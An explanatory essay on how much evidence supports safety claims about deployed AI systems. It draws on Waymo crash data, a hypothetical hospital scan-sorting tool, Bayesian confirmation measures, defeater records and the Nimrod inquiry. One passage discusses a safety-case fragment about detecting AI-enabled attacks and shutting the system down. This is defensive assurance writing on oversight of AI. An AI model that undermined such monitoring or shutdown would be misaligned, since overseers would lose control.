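Self-driving taxis provide some of the best public evidence from any AI system in use. According to Waymo's regularly updated *Safety Impact* page, by June 2026 the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. It compares this data with crash rates for human drivers, based on police records and official estimates of distance driven. The human figures cover passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The company counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

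| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Compared with the benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo's crashes are reported more completely than those of human drivers. Its cars carry sensors that detect minor contact, and the company has strong legal reasons to report it, while many human drivers never call the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. A smaller weakness is that a Waymo crash counts as a serious injury only if a police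 report confirms it, and the company records the outcome as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

One objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. Waymo replies that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis, and that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, for example in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has also done its own study. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

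The IIHS study required many judgements about which events to count. Its researchers removed incidents with no real crash and hundreds of duplicate reports. They then decided, crash by crash, whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and kept only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage and aren't required to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often any company's cars crash. IIHS concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

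Insurance claims provide a useful check because a different person, someone seeking compensation, decides what enters the record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

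*There are too few miles to judge deaths.* Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles. A rough calculation supports him. In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. City Journal reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, though neither victim was in the Waymo. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 2.9 per 100 million miles, well above the national figure. Waymo agrees that it can't yet show a significant difference in fatal crashes and doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. The 95% reduction in the table is for deaths and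 serious injuries combined.

The average driver is the wrong comparison for a robotaxi, because the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, whereas a robotaxi mostly replaces a professional driver. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage figures for taxi drivers.

Researchers made this comparison for New York but later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Their report, covered in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire vehicles. It compared three Waymo crashes with 16 involving for-hire vehicles, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. An opinion piece in City Journal had pointed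 out that the figures implied 13 crashes with death or serious injury for every fatal crash among all the city's vehicles, but almost exactly one among for-hire vehicles. That would mean taxi drivers almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone, so the taxi regulator probably used a much narrower definition of serious injury. The current version of the report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers, which is a reasonable request.

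Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so these miles could lower the rate of injury crashes even if the driving were no safer. Waymo has a good answer, which is that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

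Waymo has operated in easy conditions, as its present cities have little snow. The comparison also excludes freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Because of these limits, which Waymo accepts, the data support a claim only about surface streets in those cities.

The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each version, and that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the programme's overall effect, but a dangerous fault in a week-old update would barely change an average over 271 million miles. Waymo therefore uses a separate safety case, not these figures, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. It uses the crash data afterwards to check that this process works.

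### When the system or its use changes

A claim about a system in use can become false without anyone noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, treats every claim as limited to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment, and warns that evidence may no longer be valid after a material change to any of them.

New users may behave differently from earlier ones. If the hospital lends the tool to an emergency department, the staff there may take the ordinary queue to mean that a scan is normal, and a miss would then do more harm even at the same miss rate. Existing users change too. Radiologists who have seen the tool succeed for a year may read the ordinary queue less urgently than they did in the first week.

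New kinds of input can come from a new scanner, a children's ward or an outbreak of a disease that was rare when the supplier collected its test scans. The version record will not show these changes, because the tool is the same.

Updates by other companies are the hardest change to manage. Lee and colleagues note that such updates undermine the traditional assumption that engineers can freeze a system once they have certified it. The owner of an application built on someone else's language model can detect them by sending the model a fixed set of test cases every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Since the answers vary from run to run anyway, the owner first has to measure how much they differ when the model has not changed.

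An update also restarts the count of uses without a failure. If a supplier changes its tool every month and the hospital uses it 1,000 times a month, no version will reach the 3,000 uses needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The hospital could add the earlier months only if it had a reason to think the updates did not affect the failure rate.

### Linking claims to live measures

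A *dynamic safety case* links each claim that could stop being true to a measurement that people or software keep up to date. Lee and colleagues propose three tools for this. The builder updates the case whenever the developer has new test or monitoring results. The validator helps government bodies or accredited assessors check the evidence and whether the safety controls still work. The registry stores approved versions so that overseers can trace what changed.

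For the scan-sorting tool, the links might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Live measure | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 2: the test scans resemble the hospital's | Machines and patients' ages in this month's scans | More than 5% of scans come from a group that the test did not cover |
| Claim 4: the hospital runs the tested version and settings | A daily hash of the model file and settings | Any difference |
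| Claim 5: the tool misses no more than it did in the test | Re-readings of random scans from the ordinary queue, pooled for the current version | The estimated miss rate passes a limit set in advance |

Each measure also needs someone responsible for it and an agreed response, such as returning to the old sorting method until the review is complete. Without these, people may not look at the measure or act on it.

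The measures that are easiest to automate tend to be the least informative. The hospital can update every minute the share of scans marked urgent, but that share could stay at 8% even if the tool had started to mark the wrong scans. The re-readings test the claim directly, but they take radiologists' time and produce results slowly. A dynamic case may therefore be up to date on minor points while its main claim depends on an audit from last spring. The case should show the age of each result beside the claim.

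Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore them. The hospital can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm, but it will then detect a real decline later.

### Which evidence still holds after a change

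After a change, the hospital should identify which version, settings, inputs and users each piece of evidence depended on, and check whether any of these have changed. It doesn't have to discard the whole assurance case.

| Evidence | After the supplier updates the model | After the hospital buys a new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Applies only to the old version, so the supplier must rerun the test | Still valid for the old machines' scans |
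| Radiologists' readings of the test scans | Still valid | Still valid, but the test needs scans from the new machine |
| Comparison of the test scans with the hospital's | Still valid | Needs repeating for the new machine |
| Installation record | Needs replacing | Still valid |
| Logs and re-readings since installation | Describe the old version's performance | Still valid for the old machines' scans |

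The answer key is often the most expensive item to produce. The supplier can reuse it for each new version of the tool, because a radiologist's opinion of a scan doesn't depend on which version sorted it, provided the supplier doesn't also use those scans to train or select the model.

The hospital can compare two versions without knowing the correct answer for most scans. Suppose it runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 stored scans, and they put 150 scans in different queues. Both versions made the same decisions, and so the same misses, on the other 9,850, so radiologists need to read only the 150 to find out which version missed more. If 12 of the 150 are urgent, and the new version marked 9 of them as urgent while the old version marked only the other 3, the new version made six fewer misses on these scans.

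This comparison can't establish the miss rate of either version, because both may have left the same urgent scans in the ordinary queue. But if the hospital already has good evidence that the old version met the 2% limit, and the new version missed no more scans than the old one, the hospital can conclude that the new version also meets the limit for the kinds of scan compared. The hospital can't do this check if the supplier replaces the model remotely without letting it run both versions, so its contract should give it the right to run both before it installs the tool.

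## How much a body of evidence supports a claim

Once the hospital knows which evidence still applies to the tool it runs, it has to judge how strongly that evidence as a whole supports its claim. A record can be accurate, repeatable and traceable and still add little support for the claim if the result would probably have been the same were the claim false.

### Results that depend on whether the claim is true

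Suppose the hospital starts with a probability of 0.5 that the scan-sorting tool meets the 2% limit. It can choose between two tests, with pass rates invented here for illustration. The easy test contains only large, obvious findings. A tool that meets the limit passes it with probability 0.95, but a tool that breaks the limit passes with probability 0.90. The hard test contains small, partly hidden findings, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10.

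Bayes' theorem gives the belief that the hospital should hold after a pass. If C is the claim, ¬C its denial, E the evidence and P(C | E) the probability of C given E, then:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | ¬C) × P(¬C)]

After a pass in the easy test, belief in the claim is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 0.51. After a pass in the hard test, it is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence for the claim, even though a good tool is more likely to fail the hard test than the easy one.

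A *confirmation measure* puts a number on how much evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including three named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, the philosopher Ellery Eells and the statistician I. J. Good, who developed his with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

- Keynes: log [P(C | E) ÷ P(C)]
- Eells: P(C | E) − P(C)
- Good: log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | ¬C)]

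All three are zero when the evidence is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim. The scores for a pass in each test, using base-10 logarithms, are as follows.

| Measure | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Eells | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Good | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The measures can rank the same evidence differently. Evidence that raises belief from 0.10 to 0.30 scores higher on Keynes's and Eells's measures than evidence that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99. Good's measure reverses that ranking, because the odds rise about fourfold in the first case and elevenfold in the second. Good's ranking suits safety claims, where the last steps towards certainty are the hardest. Bloomfield and Rushby think the choice of measure matters less, since the measures usually agree on strong evidence, and they accept rough ratings in place of numbers. They see more value in the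 questions an assessor must answer to use each measure. For Good's, the assessor has to ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.

Support is different from confidence. A team that is already 95% sure of its claim is only just over 95% sure after a pass in the easy test, so it could truthfully report 95% confidence even though the test contributed almost nothing. Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. In a standard puzzle, 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, but the person still has only about a 9% chance of being ill. People asked to estimate this chance answer 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that these people are judging how strongly the result supports the diagnosis, not how probable the diagnosis is.

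Evidence can even be consistent with a claim and still count against it. Good imagined two possible worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other color, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the bird is good evidence that not all ravens are black.

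The supplier's test, with 6 misses in 600 urgent scans, helps distinguish a better tool from a worse one. A tool that misses 1% of urgent scans would miss 6 or fewer in such a test about 61% of the time, and a tool that misses just over 2% would do so about 4% of the time. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely beforehand, a result of 6 or fewer misses would raise the probability that the tool is the better one from 0.5 to about 0.93. Most of that support would disappear if the supplier had trained the tool on the test scans.

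### Combining evidence

Suppose the tool has passed the hard test, so that belief in the claim is 0.89, or odds of 8 to 1. The value of any further evidence depends on how likely that evidence is, given that the hospital already knows about the first pass.

| Second result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on the same scans again | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
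| A pass in a new, independent hard test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| A good result from a weaker check of another kind | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The rerun adds almost nothing. The weaker check, perhaps a follow-up of what happened to patients whose scans went into the ordinary queue, adds far more. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule, in which E₁ is the evidence already in hand and E₂ is the new evidence:

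P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

The best new evidence is therefore a result that would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but not if the claim is also true. This is why diverse evidence is valuable. Two tests that use different scans may still share errors from the same answer key, but the patients' later diagnoses don't depend on that key.

When items depend on one another in more complicated ways, assessors can use a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of the dependencies with a table of probabilities for each item. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use one for a software test whose marking may be unreliable. With probabilities they acknowledge are invented, a correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. Engineers derive the marking from the specification,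 so Bloomfield and Rushby then require the specification to be easy to test against. This makes correct marking more likely, which reduces the incorrect program's pass rate to 13%.

After a pass, confidence that the program is correct is 99.85% with this requirement and 99.49% without it. The difference looks small because the starting assumptions already imply about 98.5% confidence before any test. The improvement is clearer in the ratio in Good's measure, which rises from about 3 to about 7.5 with the requirement. For an AI system, checking the answer key may likewise add more support than collecting more test cases.

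### How doubt accumulates

A claim that depends on several things being true is usually less certain than any one of them. Barrett and colleagues, who proposed the panel of language models for estimating such probabilities, worked through part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a company will detect any new type of attack its AI system makes possible, and take the system offline, within seven days. The seven days consist of one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down.

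This fragment has seven components that need a probability. Each of the three steps has its evidence and a condition under which that evidence counts, and there is a further condition on the argument that joins the steps. Barrett and colleagues combined the seven in two ways. The *product* method multiplies the confidence in each. The *sum of doubts* method takes the doubt in each, which is 1 minus the confidence, and adds the doubts together. To reach 95% overall with the same confidence *p* in every component:

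- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927.
- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 0.9929.

Either way, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues also tried lower illustrative figures, such as 60% for the evidence that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. With those figures, multiplying the confidences gave about 20%, and adding up the doubts left no confidence.

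Both methods assume that the argument is sound and that the claim needs every component. The product method also assumes that the components are independent, which is doubtful here because one team and one budget may serve all three steps. The sum of doubts does not need independence, as Bloomfield and Rushby correctly say, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption. If two failures tend to happen together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, which only makes the answer more cautious.

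A whole safety case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 70 components, the product method would require about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. The method also penalises thoroughness, because a team that writes down a doubtful assumption gets a lower figure than one that relies on the same assumption without mentioning it.

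### Matching the calculation to the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods, but in the December 2025 report they no longer recommend them for general use, because the methods give very low figures and mostly ignore the argument's structure. Their new method treats doubt about a claim as a set of possible situations in which the claim is false, and calculates how much of that doubt each subclaim removes. The calculation depends on how the subclaims relate to one another. The table shows Bloomfield and Rushby's results for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

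| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole claim by an independent route | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |
| The strongest removes every doubt that the others remove | Take the highest figure | 90% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted here at 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Each step builds on the success of the earlier ones | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later steps given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
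| Nobody knows, and the claim needs all three | Sum of doubts | 55% |

The cyberattack fragment belongs in the fourth row. Each of its estimates is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them is correct and the low result needs no adjustment.

The same three figures can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, so an assessor's view of how the subclaims relate may affect the result more than the evidence does. When the relationship is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several possibilities and investigating the relationship further if the result changes much.

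Bloomfield and Rushby multiply each result by the confidence in any condition attached to the step. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. They are only 90% sure that the two are independent, so they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This is too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and adding a second source of support can't reduce that just because the two share weaknesses. Counting only the 95% from testing if the sources aren't independent would give 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

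The weighted average is correct when exactly one part applies at a time, for example, when the next scan comes from either an old machine or a new one. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend it for arguments that cover several hazards or components, where the claim often needs every part to hold. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the tool meets the limit on old machines and 50% sure that it does on new ones. With equal weights, the average is 72.5%, but the hospital can't be more than 50% sure that the tool meets the limit on both.

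### Counterexamples to earlier methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve earlier proposals for NASA. The inventors had usually supported their method with one example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, changed the inputs, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the main types of counterexample:

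- *One weak claim among many.* If 19 of 20 subclaims have strong support and one has almost none, many methods still give high confidence in the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers should first decide whether every subclaim is true, and would reject this argument before calculating anything.
- *Splitting a claim.* Subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If somebody divides the stronger one into ten narrower claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a tenth of a test programme deserves less confidence than the whole. Their weights provide a better answer: if the ten narrow claims share the weight of the original, the result stays at 72.5%.
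- *A worthless list of hazards.* In one method, cutting confidence that the hazard list is complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. The new method would give 76.5% and 0.009%, and reviewers would have rejected an argument with such a list anyway.

The replies work better for extreme cases than for moderate ones. If reviewers have 99% confidence in 19 subclaims and 60% in one, they might well accept all 20 as true, and an equally weighted average would be 97%. Protection against a weak subclaim therefore depends on the reviewers' yes-or-no judgement, which may be as fallible as the numbers. Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies to show that a method gives trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby offer derivations and worked examples, so that request remains unanswered.

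### Looking for reasons to doubt

Some older methods let counter-evidence stay in a finished case, where enough favourable evidence can outweigh it. Bloomfield and Rushby instead require the team to resolve every defeater, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt, before anyone calculates confidence. Their rule is better for serious objections, because a single counterexample can refute a claim however much evidence supports it.

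Barrett and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to a trial, in which the defence argues as strongly as it can and the prosecution corrects its bias. They propose searching in three rounds, with the team that wrote the case revising it after each one. In the first round, that team looks for weaknesses in its own case, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Experts from elsewhere in the company attack the case in the second round, and outsiders attack it in the third. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

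A claim with an unresolved defeater has no support, and neither does any claim that rests on it. Suppose a radiologist at the hospital points out that a collapsed lung is harder to see when the patient is lying down, and that nearly all the test scans show patients standing. This is a defeater for Claim 2, that the test scans resemble the hospital's own. The hospital could refute it by finding that it rarely scans patients lying down. If the doubt is justified, the supplier can test the tool on scans of patients lying down, or the hospital can decide not to use the tool on those scans. The hospital could also accept the doubt as a residual risk, if it can show that the likelihood and harm of being wrong are small enough. Small doubts can still add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby would limit their number as well as their size.

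*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 46 papers to propose a standard record, or card, for each defeater. The card records which claim or evidence is in doubt, why the doubt matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the team has responded, and a status such as open, mitigated or residual. One example card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors are more reliable than one, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. The card's status is still open, and it notes that the proposed fix isn't available on every aircraft.

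The record should also include dismissed doubts and the reasons for dismissing them, so that a later reviewer can check whether those reasons still hold. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make its case look robust. A card can't prevent this, but letting an outside challenger add cards makes it harder.

### A conclusion decided in advance

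On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, a government inquiry's report, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Its writers widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. In an extract reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks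 and prevented the loss. He later told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that the exercise had produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe when it "manifestly was not".

The many documents provided little evidence by Good's measure, because people who assume that an aircraft is safe will write much the same documents whether or not it is. The 30 years of flying were evidence of safety, but weaker than they seemed, because the fire risks had lain dormant and were compatible with a long run of safe flights. An independent adviser did not prevent the failure either. A developer of a popular chatbot could make the same mistake by assuming from years without a known disaster that the chatbot is safe, and treating the safety case as paperwork. To guard against this, the developer can write down before each test what result would make it delay the release.

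### Alternatives to a number

Numerical and verbal estimates have both misled people making serious decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although engineers were worried about its seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

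In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. To call a claim true or false, assessors normally need consistent evidence with an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a sound method, and somebody must have looked for counter-evidence. They may also assume a claim if they can reliably enforce or monitor it. Hafver and colleagues apply this to a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool matched experts who examined the same images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure, and that one unresolved doubt is enough to make the main claim uncertain.

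This result is good because it shows the team what to investigate next. But the method can't distinguish a case with one small doubt from a case with ten large ones, since it labels both uncertain. Hafver and colleagues think nobody should accept either case. They have not yet tested the method on a real case. The hospital can't wait for complete certainty, so it would still need a way to decide which doubts to accept.

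*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) keeps the words but gives each one a numerical range. For example, "high" confidence definitely covers 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers the values just outside. Users write readable rules for combining the words, such as that a claim has low confidence if either piece of evidence does, which makes the reasoning easy to inspect. However, that range is far below the 99.3% that the cyberattack fragment would need, so a safety team would have to define words for narrower ranges near the top of the scale.

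Another approach counts the doubts that a team has resolved, for example 18 out of 20. This gives the team a clear list of work and a sense of progress, but it counts fatal and trivial objections equally, and the result depends on who wrote the list. A team that found 20 doubts and resolved 18 may know more about its system than a team that found two and resolved both. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. Resolving a doubt should probably raise confidence above that level if the investigation could have confirmed the doubt, for the same reason that passing a hard test is better evidence than passing an easy one.

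Courts use standards of proof that vary with the harm a mistake would do, along with a rule about who has to prove the case. In an English civil case, a party usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts also have an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. The main test in Bloomfield and Rushby's method resembles the criminal standard, because an assurance case passes only if no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

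The comparison with law has limits. Courts mostly decide what happened in the past, while the hospital needs to predict how the tool will perform on future scans. The civil standard would also be far too weak for many safety claims, as it would let the hospital install a tool that had a 49% chance of breaking the limit. How much confidence is enough depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, where *P* is the confidence that the assurance case is right:

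overall risk = *P* × risk if the case is right + (1 − *P*) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose the hospital is 90% confident in its case. If the case is right, the tool misses 1% of urgent scans, and if it is wrong, the tool misses 8%. The expected miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. If the tool would instead miss 30% when the case is wrong, the expected miss rate would be 3.9% at the same confidence. The hospital could respond by gathering more evidence, or by having radiologists read the ordinary queue sooner, which would reduce the harm of each miss.

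### What practitioners do

Engineers who write and review assurance cases seldom seem keen to calculate confidence. Diemert, Weber and Caleb Shortt interviewed 19 of them about how they gain confidence in a case. The most common methods were peer review, arguing through defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some doubted whether a subtle judgement could be "reduced to a number" and whether numerical methods gave trustworthy results. Interviewees also mentioned the extra work, poor guidance and the difficulty of interpreting the results.

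*Certus*, by Diemert and Weber, describes some of the difficulties of expressing confidence as a number. Nobody can easily explain why 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and a manager may misread 0.93 confidence as a 7% chance that the system will fail. One established method needs four numbers for every item at the bottom of the argument and at least three for every step above it, which is a lot of work in a large case.

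Nineteen interviews can't show how common each practice is, and they record what people said they do, not whether those practices find errors. Bloomfield and Rushby offer their calculations as a supplement to review and argument, mainly to compare designs and find the parts of a case that most need more evidence. This use is sensible because it depends more on which figures are lowest than on their exact values. An organisation that relies on review could also measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting known flaws in a practice case and counting how many they catch.
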